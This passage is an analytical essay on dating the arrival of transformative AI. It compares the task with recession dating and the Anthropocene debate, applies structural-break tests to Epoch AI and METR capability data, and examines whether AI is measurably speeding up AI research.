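The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, dates American recessions, and the US government publishes no dates of its own. The NBER's dating committee, formed in 1978, looks for the month when economic activity peaked. A recession runs from that peak to the trough, when activity stops falling.

According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the committee first asks whether a fall in economic activity was deep, widespread and lasting. A fall that is extreme in one of these respects can make up for weakness in another. The 2020 slump lasted only two months, but the committee counted it as a recession because it was so deep and widespread. To find the month of the peak, the committee mainly consults six monthly measures: personal income excluding government transfers, jobs on company payrolls, employment in a survey of households,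 consumer spending, manufacturing and trade sales, and industrial production. It adjusts the money figures for inflation and has no fixed rule for weighting the six measures.

These measures seldom peak together. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) dated the start of the great recession of that period, and the evidence in front of the committee pointed to peaks almost a year apart:

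| Measure | Peak in the data available in December 2008 |
|---|---|
| Gross domestic income (quarterly) | July–September 2007 |
| Employment, household survey | November 2007 |
| Jobs on company payrolls | December 2007 |
| Personal income without transfers | December 2007 |
| Industrial production | January 2008 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | June 2008 |
| Gross domestic product (quarterly) | April–June 2008 |

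The committee chose December 2007. It regarded the payroll count, from a large survey of employers, as the most reliable measure of employment. That count had fallen every month since December. Domestic income and domestic product should in principle be equal, because every sale is also somebody's income, but their estimates peaked three quarters apart.

The NBER's committee announced the peak almost a year after it occurred. *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008), published just after the recession began, still gave November 2001 as the latest turning point, so the expansion was officially continuing. The committee could hardly have done better at the time, because a peak can be identified only from what follows it, and almost nothing had followed yet.

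The monthly figures also fluctuate, and statisticians revise them, which is why the Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* says that dating a recession can take a year or more. Suppose a series falls by chance in one month out of five even when the economy is healthy. Declaring a recession after a single fall would then produce many false alarms. If the monthly movements are independent, three falls in a row happen by chance only once in 125 times, so waiting two more months removes most of the false alarms. Statistical tests for a change of trend involve the same trade-off between speed and confidence.

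A simpler rule would not have been faster in 2008. Newspapers often define a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling domestic product, but the official figures at the time showed growth at rates of 0.8% and 2.8% in the first two quarters of 2008, according to IndustryWeek's *Officially, U.S. in Recession Since December 2007*. Jeffrey Frankel, who sat on the committee, pointed out in *NBER Eggheads Finally Proclaim Recession* (2008) that critics' complaints were incompatible. He noted that the country had not yet had two negative quarters in a row, so people who wanted that rule were asking the committee to wait even longer. Government statisticians later revised the first quarter's growth to a fall, so anyone who had relied on the early figure would have concluded that the economy was still growing three months into the recession.

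Since 1978, NBER's Business Cycle Dating Committee has never changed a date it had announced. It avoids revisions by waiting four to 21 months before announcing a date. According to NBER's figures, it took about seven months on average to announce a peak and about fifteen to announce a trough. The recessions of 1990 and 2020 were already over when the committee announced their starts. It announced the start of the 2001 recession in that recession's last month, and the start of the 1980 recession one month before its last month. An employer who waited for the official start would still have had six months or more of recession ahead only in 1982 and 2008.

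An analyst of AI therefore needs to give both the date something began and the date the evidence became good enough to say so. She should expect to wait for a date that nobody will have to change, so if she needs one early, she should call it provisional and say when she will review it.

### The Anthropocene

Around 2000 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen argued that people had changed the Earth so much that the Holocene, the fairly stable period since the last ice age, was over. He called the new period the Anthropocene and at first suggested that it began with the Industrial Revolution in the late eighteenth century. A working group of geologists and other scholars began studying the idea in 2009 and eventually chose the middle of the twentieth century, when population, industry and pollution began to grow much faster. To make the Anthropocene a formal epoch, the group also needed a physical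 boundary, a level in some deposit that geologists could match to the same moment worldwide.

The working group found its boundary in the mud of Crawford Lake in Ontario, which settles in yearly layers that researchers can count. It used plutonium as the marker because fallout from nuclear weapons tests spread round the globe almost at once. McCarthy, Patterson and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution analysis of the varved succession at Crawford lake across the base*, explain that they first proposed 1950, partly because radiocarbon dating counts from that year by convention. The layers were so thin that the team had to combine several years of mud for each plutonium measurement, so they could not tell which year plutonium levels rose. New cores taken in April 2023 let them measure single years. They found that they had been dating the layers one year too early, and that plutonium jumped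 between the layers for 1951 and 1952. The first hydrogen bomb test took place on 1 November 1952, and the working group voted for that year.

Even plutonium gives a start date only once someone sets a threshold. In one of the earlier cores, the mud from 1946–47 already contained 0.0012 becquerels per gram, which the team attributes to the atomic bombs of 1945. The figure for 1950–53 was four times as high. The plutonium record could therefore support 1945 for the first trace, 1952 for the first major rise or 1963 for the peak. Other records from the same lake give earlier dates. The nitrogen in the mud shifts around 1911, which McCarthy and colleagues link to the industrial production of fertiliser and to new steel mills nearby, and farming by Indigenous villagers had changed the layers as early as the late thirteenth century.

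In March 2024 the responsible committee of geologists rejected a proposal for an Anthropocene epoch starting around 1950, by 12 votes to 4 with 3 abstentions. The International Union of Geological Sciences approved the decision that month (IUGS 2024). The union's longer account, *The Anthropocene*, reports three objections. People had been altering the environment since early farming, long before 1950. An epoch shorter than one human lifetime fits poorly into a time scale whose units last thousands or millions of years. Human influence arrived at different times in different places, so a single worldwide start date misrepresents it.

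Several of the critics preferred to call the Anthropocene an event, which in geology can be a very long process. The Great Oxygenation, in which oxygen built up in the early atmosphere, lasted from about 2.4 to 2.1 billion years ago, and geologists have never needed to give it a formal boundary. *The Anthropocene as an event, not an epoch* (2022) argues that an event can include both early and recent human influence and allow for differences between places. *The Anthropocene is best understood as an ongoing, intensifying, diachronous event* (Walker, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) describes the Anthropocene as still unfolding and growing stronger, with no fixed lower boundary.

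The 2024 decision to reject the epoch still stands, but its supporters continue to argue for it. In September 2026 Jan Zalasiewicz, Colin Waters and Martin Head, who had worked on the proposal, wrote in Hindustan Times (*Anthropocene was rejected as geological epoch*) that nobody had disputed the evidence of a worldwide change in the mid-twentieth century. In their view, the dispute was about whether to declare an epoch after only seven decades. They also believe that a formal definition would help people talk about the same thing. This argument has some merit, since Zalasiewicz, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *What should the Anthropocene mean?*, count four main ways in which different groups use the word. Others object to how the geologists reached their decision. Jürgen Renn, a member of the working group, told Berliner Zeitung (*Das Menschenzeitalter*) that he could live with any outcome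 but wanted a more transparent process.

Two of the three objections also bear on AI, while the one about the length of epochs concerns only the conventions of geology. Early farming counts against 1952 only if the date is supposed to mark the first human influence on the planet. Supporters mean it to mark the first influence that changed the whole planet at once, and by that standard they have a strong case. Similarly, someone who dates transformative AI to 2022 can admit that useful AI existed before then, as long as the date marks something that earlier AI had not done.

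Uneven change is harder to date. Mapping Ignorance's *The scientific life of Anthropocene beyond stratigraphy* (2026) describes the boundary at Crawford Lake as "An excellent marker, but for what?" Plutonium is easy to find everywhere and arrived at about the same time as the growth in population, industry and pollution, but it did not cause that growth. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a similar marker for AI, because everyone can agree on the day and people in many countries noticed it at once. But it does not measure how far AI had changed anyone's work. AI may transform programming in one year, hospital work ten years later and farming in poor countries later still. A single year would then be right for some people and badly wrong for others, so it would be more accurate to call the change an event and date its arrival separately in each field.

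### Dating AI by the same rules

Suppose someone claims that AI began doing most of the work on AI in 2026. The three cases suggest checking the claim in four steps:

1. Name the series and the threshold. One possibility is AI's share of the code that Anthropic approves, with a threshold of 50%.
2. State the delay. If the company takes two months to publish a figure and the analyst wants the share to stay above half for six months, she cannot confirm a date until eight months after it. A series on productivity would need far longer, as the decades between factories' adoption of electricity and the resulting gains suggest.
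3. Expect revision, and say what would cause it. Suppose the company had counted code as AI's work even when engineers later rewrote most of it. Correcting this might cut a share of 80% to 45% and undo the date.
4. Give a range, or several dates. On Anthropic's published figures, AI's share of the code passed half at some point between January 2025 and May 2026. If AI has to run most of the research as well, the threshold was still ahead in August 2026.

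The claim that transformative AI began in 2026 then becomes two checkable claims, one about code and one about research. The 2026 date may be wrong for code, which could have passed the halfway mark in 2025.

The comparison with the three cases fails in an important respect because all their dates were chosen after the event. Toynbee knew that an industrial revolution had happened and was looking for its beginning. Nobody can yet know as much about AI. The NBER's committee can also compare each downturn with many earlier ones, but there has been no earlier transition to transformative AI. Geologists could spend fifteen years on a proposal because their answer would not affect the lake.

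A planner has to choose a start date while the change is under way, and waiting until the date is reliable can leave her too little time to act on it. Suppose the transition takes three years, and she waits 21 months to be sure it has started, as long as the NBER once waited to declare a recession over. She then has 15 months left, so a response that takes two years to work will be nine months late, even if her start date is exactly right.

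## Testing whether a trend changed in a given year

Anyone who dates transformative AI from a change of pace is claiming a structural break, a date when the process behind a data series changes, for example to a faster growth rate. Statistical tests for such breaks on two measures of AI capability point to 2024 rather than 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The evidence for 2024 is fairly good, but it concerns scores on certain kinds of task, and a rise in scores falls far short of a transformation.

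### Why an exponential curve has no start

As the neuroscientist Anil Seth pointed out, an exponential curve always looks flat behind and steep ahead, so the place where it seems to bend depends on where the chart ends. Suppose an ability doubles every year, and define the bend as the point where the curve reaches a tenth of the chart's height. The bend then always comes 3.3 years before the chart ends, because a tenfold rise takes that long. If the chart ends at the start of 2020, the bend is in September 2016. If it ends at the start of 2026, the bend is in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's launch. A start date read off the later chart would reflect only when that chart ended.

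A logarithmic scale, on which every doubling has the same height, solves this problem. Steady exponential growth becomes a straight line, and a real change in the growth rate becomes a bend that stays at the same date whichever years are plotted. But a logarithmic scale is wrong for a series that grows by steady amounts. A score that rises by 10 points a year from 10 to 50 grows by 100% in its first year and 25% in its last, so on a logarithmic scale it seems to slow down. The analyst has to decide in advance what steady progress would look like.

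### The test step by step

1. Choose the series and its scale before looking at the results. An analyst who tries five unrelated series on two scales has up to ten chances to find a break by luck. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, she will get at least one false alarm 40% of the time.
2. Fit one trend to the whole period, and add up the squares of the gaps between the figures and the trend.
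3. Fit two trends, one before the suspected date and one after it, and add up the squared gaps again. The total can't rise, because two trends can do anything that one can.
4. Compare the totals, and check whether the second is lower by more than chance would explain.
5. If the data suggested the date, use a stricter threshold.
6. Repeat the test on placebo dates, when nothing important is supposed to have happened. A launch month that does no better than these is not special.

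The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, makes the comparison for a date fixed in advance:

F = ((S₁ − S₂) ÷ k) ÷ (S₂ ÷ (n − 2k))

S₁ is the total for one trend, S₂ is the total for two, and n is the number of observations. The number of quantities that define each trend is k, which is one for an average and two for a sloping line.

Suppose an analyst has monthly growth rates for an ability, 21 from before a product launch and 21 from after it. Growth averaged 3.0% a month before the launch and 3.9% after. The squared differences between the monthly rates and the overall average add up to 48.5. They add up to only 40 when each rate is compared with the average for its own period. With k = 1, F is 8.5 ÷ (40 ÷ 40), or 8.5. If growth had not changed, F would exceed about 4.1 only 5% of the time, so she has good evidence of a change, provided that she chose the launch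 date before looking at the data.

If she instead tried every month and kept the one with the largest statistic, 4.1 is far too low a threshold. With 20 unrelated dates, at least one would pass a 5% test by luck 64% of the time. Dates in the same series share most of their data, so the real figure is lower but still well above 5%. The sup-Wald test, also called the Quandt-Andrews test, corrects for the search by comparing the largest statistic across all permitted dates with a threshold that the econometrician Donald Andrews derived for that maximum. For one changing quantity in a long series, the threshold is about 8.85, compared with 3.84 for a single date fixed in advance. Her 8.5 therefore passes if she fixed the date in advance but narrowly fails if she searched for it.

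The sup-Wald test usually excludes the first and last 15% of dates as possible break points, because a trend fitted to only a few observations is unreliable. A monthly series from January 2022 to October 2026 has 58 observations, and 15% of them is almost nine months, so the test can't show whether the decisive change came much later than January 2026.

A series may also change pace more than once. An analyst who tests for only one break may find none in a series that slowed in 2022 and sped up in 2024, because the two changes partly cancel out. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron devised a method for finding several breaks. The analyst finds the single break date that fits best, then the best pair, then the best three, and accepts another break only if it improves the fit by more than chance would. Each stretch must have a minimum length, so the method needs plenty of data. If the minimum is five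 observations, a series of 17 has room for only two breaks.

In their simplest form, all these tests assume that the gaps between the figures and the trend are independent. Gaps in AI records are not, because a record score never falls and developers build each model on what they learned from the last. A model above the trend therefore probably has a successor above it too, and such runs can look like breaks. One remedy is to simulate thousands of series that have the same kind of runs but no break, and count how often the test finds a break anyway.

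### The bend in Epoch's index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, AI systems usually get close to full marks on a benchmark within one to three years, so no single benchmark can track progress for long.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks for a break in this index. The analysis covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, but the fit uses only the 17 that set a new record. Epoch's analysts fitted one straight line to these records, and then two lines that had to meet at the break. They tried 5,000 dates for the break, leaving out those near either end of the period. The two lines fit best with the break at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, which they round to a 90% increase.

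A single straight line accounts for about 94% of the variation in the records, and the bent line accounts for 96.5%. The bent line also did better on both of the standard scores the analysts used, which penalise extra flexibility. By one of these scores the data favour the bend by 5.7 to 1, so someone who had thought a bend and a straight line equally likely should now give the bend a probability of about 85%. That is probably a little too high, because the penalty treats the break date as one ordinary quantity, although the analysts searched thousands of dates for it. The F statistic for the change of slope is about 10, which is above Andrews's threshold of 8.85, but he derived his thresholds for long series without a trend, which are very different from 17 rising records.

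The estimated break date of 8 April is also very imprecise. When the analysts repeated the fit on resampled data, 90% of the breaks fell between March 2023 and August 2024, and 90% of the estimated speed-ups were between 1.3 and 3.1 times. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, before this range of dates.

One of the 17 records also seems to have the wrong date. The table behind the analysis lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 points, dated May 2024. A later Epoch AI table lists the May version at 127.2 points and a September version at 132.7. Removing this record and refitting moves the best break by only about a month, to May 2024, and the rate still roughly doubles.

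Using three record scores instead of 17 can make a speedup look much larger. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6 in April 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The record rose by about 1.7 points a year between the first two models (1.8 points in 1.07 years) and about 16 points a year between the last two (39.4 points in 2.4 years). Progress seems to have become almost ten times as fast, whereas the longer baseline shows its rate roughly doubling.

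Nearly all of the difference comes from the rate before the break. GPT-4 was itself a leap, and if one counts from the top of a leap, the following year looks flat. The scores in Epoch AI's first table give very different rates up to GPT-4 Turbo, depending on the record one starts from:

| Starting record | Score | Points a year until April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 104.0 | 9.9 |
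| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 118.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 | 1.4 |

The figure for GPT-4 is 1.4 here rather than 1.7 because the 127.6 comes from a later edition of the index. Even 1.4 is barely distinguishable from zero, since the uncertainty range for GPT-4's score is 114.6 to 132.7. The figure of "8 points a year before the break" is also a simplification. In the table, the record rose by almost 15 points between December 2021 and March 2022, and by fewer than nine in the next two years. Allowing for two breaks might reveal a slowdown in 2022 as well as the speed-up in 2024, although Epoch AI warns that the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

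The April 2024 break is weaker evidence than some writers have claimed. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) calls it statistically significant and cites it as evidence that AI goes through long standstills interrupted by sudden leaps. But Epoch's analysts reported no significance test, and a rise of 8 points a year is not a standstill. The leaps described in the paper include ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024 and the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. All three dates fall outside the 90% range for the break.

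### A sudden break or a smooth acceleration

The first analysis did not compare a line with a single break to a smooth curve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single break allows. This matters for choosing a start date because a curve that steepens gradually has no specific date when the acceleration began.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) addressed the question by comparing eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data and scored its predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. Prediction is a harder test than fit because a curve that follows noise fits past data well but predicts badly.

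The researchers found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures: an index of mathematics benchmarks, the Capabilities Index, and the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The best predictions came from separate lines for ordinary models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the study is better evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up on a particular date.

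The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. On this benchmark, models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML had only about a year of results from before the first reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The exception is still a reason for caution, because the other three measures are weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes it easier to train models on them. Progress in fields such as nursing or diplomacy may not have sped up.

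Epoch AI updated the comparison in September 2026. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the record for reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year and the record for other models by 6. The trend line for reasoning models also started almost five points above the other one. This jump may explain why the first analysis put the break in April. Its two lines had to meet, so they could only approximate a jump in September by bending earlier.

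The update does not test September against other dates. Its analysts counted every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so dividing models into reasoning and non-reasoning groups is nearly the same as dividing them by release date. The update does allow a check for a second acceleration in 2026. The reasoning trend, fitted to records up to June, implied a score of about 165 for early September, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, well within that range, so the index gives no sign of a second acceleration that year.

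### What a point on the index is worth

"Nearly twice as fast" has a clear meaning for a car, because every kilometre is the same length. Points on a capabilities index are different. Epoch AI built its mathematics index with a formula from educational testing, and the Capabilities Index rests on a similar idea:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The researchers find the values that best reproduce the actual results, then rescale ability so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models, and the size of that gap depends on the formula.

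*General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the index with IQ. The step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, even though both are 15 points. A different scale could therefore remove a bend in the trend. Suppose the record score is 110 in one year, 126 two years later and 158 two years after that, so the rate of increase doubles from 8 points a year to 16. If every point above 126 counted for half, the scores would be 110, 126 and 142. The rate would then be 8 points a year throughout, and every model would keep its rank.

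The choice of benchmarks matters too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the index now includes seven newly added benchmarks. Between the December 2025 and September 2026 editions, the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1, although the model had not changed. Shifts this small do not remove the bend, but an analyst should still keep a copy of the edition she used.

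The best reply to these doubts comes from METR's time horizon, which has a more natural unit. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Epoch's analysts applied the same break test to it and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024. Because time horizons are measured in hours of work, a change in the Capabilities Index's unit can't explain that speed-up. But the two measures are not fully independent, since both rely on software tasks. *General capability* also argues that benchmarks depend heavily on the models they measure. If people who write tests favour the kinds of task at which new models are improving, progress on several benchmarks could speed up together while progress in other abilities did not.

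### Three doubling times from one series

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three estimates of how fast the horizon is growing. The yearly rates follow from the doubling times.

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

If the horizon had grown at one steady rate, the three doubling times would be about equal. Instead they get shorter, as they would if progress had sped up, but an unlucky starting point can have the same effect. By METR's new estimates, the GPT-4 of March 2023 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, the GPT-4 of November 2023 had 3.6 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 320 minutes two years later. A line to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 151 days if it starts from the March model and 116 days if it starts from the November model. The horizon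 barely moved in the eight months between the two GPT-4 models, so leaving those months out makes growth look faster.

METR's choice of tasks also affects the result. For the January edition, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old set (range 129 to 211) and is 131 days on the new one (range 107 to 161). The long-run figure of 196 days is within the first range but above the second. An analyst could therefore have found clear evidence of acceleration only on the new set, even though the AI models were largely the same. Switching to the new set lowered the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR considers the new set an improvement, but thinks it probably measures a slightly different range of difficulty.

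*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the January edition confirms a speed-up that METR had first suggested from only six data points. This is partly right, because the models released since then are new evidence and the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days even on the old tasks. The further drop to 89 days comes mostly from the change of tasks, so it should not count as further confirmation.

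A later measurement provides a better check. Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. From that starting point, a doubling time of 196 days implies a horizon of about 9 hours by early April 2026, 131 days about 11 hours, and 89 days about 15 hours. The best system in April had a horizon of roughly 17 hours, according to Globaia's summary of METR's results. A METR researcher writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 2019 to 2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that her own recent forecasts already seem much too conservative. The April figure therefore fits the faster trends better, though it comes from one system and the least reliable part of METR's scale.

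In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The correction has little effect on the evidence about whether progress sped up. If Opus 4.5's horizon is reduced by the full 20%, from 320 minutes to 256, and earlier models' horizons stay the same, the doubling time measured from November 2023 rises only from 116 days to 122.

The shortage of long tasks is a more serious problem. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. The January edition of the task set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Even for Opus 4.5, the uncertainty range was 170 to 729 minutes, and METR warns that values above 16 hours are less reliable still. When a system can do nearly every task in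 the set, a few more successes or failures can move its horizon by many hours. The 2024 speed-up is probably real, since it appears on both sets of tasks and helped predict later results, but this series can't show whether another occurred in 2026.

### Two studies that count against the obvious dates

In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) tested whether 2022 was a turning point. They combined monthly counts of American AI patents with Google searches for 20 terms such as "machine learning" and "ChatGPT". For each month of 2022, they took the 12 months before and the 12 months after, and checked whether two separate models, one for each half, fit the data better than a single model. Four of the months contained an important event, such as the launch of ChatGPT in November, and the other eight served as placebo dates.

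February, a placebo month, ranked first of the 12, and ChatGPT's month ranked 11th. Splitting the data improved the combined score in only two of the 12 cases. Rafe and Das call the analysis exploratory and conclude that it shows no break tied to any of the events.

This is weak evidence against 2022. Twelve months is very little data for fitting a model with many parts, which probably explains why most splits made matters worse. The windows for November and December share 23 of their 24 months, so a placebo month can pick up most of any effect that ChatGPT had. With only 12 candidates, any given month had a 1 in 12 chance of ranking first by luck, so no month could have passed a 5% test. Patents are also a slow measure, because the US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing. An invention that ChatGPT inspired in December 2022 would have appeared in mid-2024,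 after the data end.

The preprint is also inconsistent. According to its text, none of the four events ranks among the top three months, but its table puts the release of the image generator DALL-E 2 second. The link between patents and searches shifted most at ChatGPT's launch, by a separate measure that did not count towards the ranking. Still, the study shows how to run a placebo test, and its result should make people less confident that a famous launch must be visible in every series.

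Ziółko, Niedziałkowski and Szyma (2026), in *The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle*, applied the sup-Wald test to the correlation between growth in IT investment and growth in GDP in the United States, using quarterly data from 1995 to 2025. They had assumed an "AI era" that began in 2021, but the test put the break in the third quarter of 2014, with a statistic of 9.69 against a threshold of 8.85. The correlation was +0.45 before the break and −0.12 afterwards.

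When they tested their own boundary between the 2009–2019 period and the AI era, the change in the correlation had a 4% probability of arising by chance. That would pass a 5% test, but they had run four such tests, and correcting for this raised the probability to 16%. So an analyst who assumes a boundary from the history of technology can miss a larger change elsewhere in the same data.

The 2014 date is fragile. Ziółko and colleagues searched for breaks in three pairs of series, and allowing for three searches would raise the threshold to roughly 11, above 9.69. The quarters after 2014 also include the pandemic slump and rebound of 2020, and a few extreme quarters can change a correlation substantially. From 2009 to 2019, a period that spans the supposed break but excludes the pandemic, the correlation was still +0.33. Even a firm break in 2014 would not date a change in AI, because the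 correlation measures how closely IT spending moves with the economy, which can change independently of how much companies spend on AI.

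## Checking whether AI is speeding up research

Many people who date transformative AI to the present rely on the claim that AI now speeds up its own development, but nobody has yet shown that AI is causing AI research as a whole to accelerate. AI does write most of the code at Anthropic, and in late 2026 it helped solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics. But although AI companies publish a lot about how much of the work AI does, they publish very little about how much sooner better AI arrives as a result.

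### When each gain makes the next one easier

A simple equation describes the feedback loop:

yearly improvement = k × A^ε

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A, the efficiency of AI methods, by the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. A doubles when researchers can train an equally good system with half the computing power. The number k stands for whatever stays fixed, such as the number of researchers and chips. The exponent ε, an elasticity, is the percentage by which the yearly improvement rises when A rises by 1%.

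Better methods push ε up because they produce more capable AI, which finds further improvements faster. They can also push it down, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. If ε is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before, and if it is below 1, each takes longer. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

| ε | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
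|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

If ε is 0.5, AI keeps improving, but the tenth doubling takes more than 22 years. If ε is 1.5, infinitely many doublings take only 41 months in total, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict mathematical sense. No real system can become infinitely capable, so ε would have to fall before the 41 months were up.

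Cunningham and colleagues disagree with I. J. Good's view that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. They argue that ε could still be below 1 if the difficulty of making discoveries grew faster than the machines' ability to make them.

Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that AI is driving it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a similar model, in which higher baseline productivity speeds up progress without changing whether the loop amplifies itself. In the equation above, if a company doubles k by hiring people and buying chips, every doubling time in the table halves, but the pattern in each row stays the same. The faster rise in capability scores since 2024 could likewise have come from a new way of training models, with AI contributing little to the research.

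The loop can also amplify itself before anyone notices. With ε at 1.1, the four doublings would take 12, 11.2, 10.4 and 9.7 months. The doubling time would fall by a fifth in three and a half years, which is about as large as the uncertainty in METR's estimates of the doubling time it measures. Looking at one company may also miss the amplification, since *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that companies that share improvements can form a self-amplifying system even when none of them would be one alone.

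### Chips and human judgement

ε can change as AI improves, because research needs several things at once and AI supplies only some of them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the need for computing power with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

T is the computing power used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 20 adds nothing until the company has more chips. The limit is less strict for real methods, but in one estimate the paper cites, they improve 2.5-fold a year for the largest systems and only 1.5-fold for small ones, which suggests that new methods depend on scale.

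The supply of chips for experiments also limits AI research. In 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went on the final training of its products, and the rest went on experiments and other training runs. An AI that produced ten times as many ideas would still have to test them on the same machines. Better AI can earn the money to buy more chips, so this limit may loosen, but slowly. Data centres also face local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

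Human judgement is the other likely limit. Somebody has to decide which questions are worth asking, what results would answer them and when to give up. If AI can do everything except this, adding more AI helps less and less, because the people making these decisions are already busy.

### Why tenfold coding is not tenfold research

Clark told the International Monetary Fund that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to explain why adding processors speeds up a program less than one might hope, shows what that could mean for research:

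overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the time that the faster step used to take, and s is how many times as fast it has become. A ten-week project might have four weeks of coding, three weeks of waiting for experiments and three weeks of planning and interpreting. If coding becomes ten times as fast, it takes 0.4 weeks and the project takes 6.4, so research is only 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would save only four weeks, making research 1.7 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up in coding to double the speed of research, coding must have taken up 56% of the time beforehand.

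The same arithmetic can produce a short burst of progress that looks like the start of an explosion. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost of training by a factor of 1.8. Making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total by a factor of 1.98, and no further improvement can push the factor past 2. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a growth spurt, and they expect spurts because AI will be much better at some parts of the work than at others.

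Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same projects. In practice, when AI makes code quicker to write, they may build tools they would otherwise have skipped or prepare several experiments at once, so the gain could be larger than the formula gives. It could also be smaller, since some of the extra code is probably of little use.

### What the companies report

Several measures of AI's part in research are now public:

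| Measure | Figure | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "led" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| Lines of approved code per Anthropic engineer per day | About eight times as many by mid-2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
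| Gain in productivity from Claude, as Anthropic's staff estimate it | About fourfold in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Gain in productivity from AI, as technical workers estimate it | 1.4-fold to twofold in May 2026 | METR |
| Research decisions on which Claude did better than human researchers | 50% for models of 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing spent on running AI to write code | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |

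Claude "leads" a piece of work if it does the work with only high-level human supervision. In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities.

The companies supplied all the figures in the table except METR's, which are workers' guesses about their own productivity. Such guesses deserve suspicion. Cunningham and colleagues note that an influential 2025 study found AI was making experienced programmers less productive. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high but that the upward trend in such estimates is clear.

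OpenAI's 100-fold rise could be from 0.05% to 5%, and it shows that the company is using far more AI, not that it is learning faster. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. That is compatible with a large speed-up in coding, because the ten-week project would also have fallen short of twofold. The technology writer Ramez Naam read the trend as flat in OpenAI's chart of how its models do on real research tasks.

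In September 2026, after the months when Claude's share of the "led" work grew quickly, the record on Epoch AI's index was still following its trend. If AI's help had been both large and quick to take effect, the record should have started to rise above that trend. Perhaps the help only made up for the growing difficulty of the research, or perhaps the benefits had not yet reached released models.

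### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

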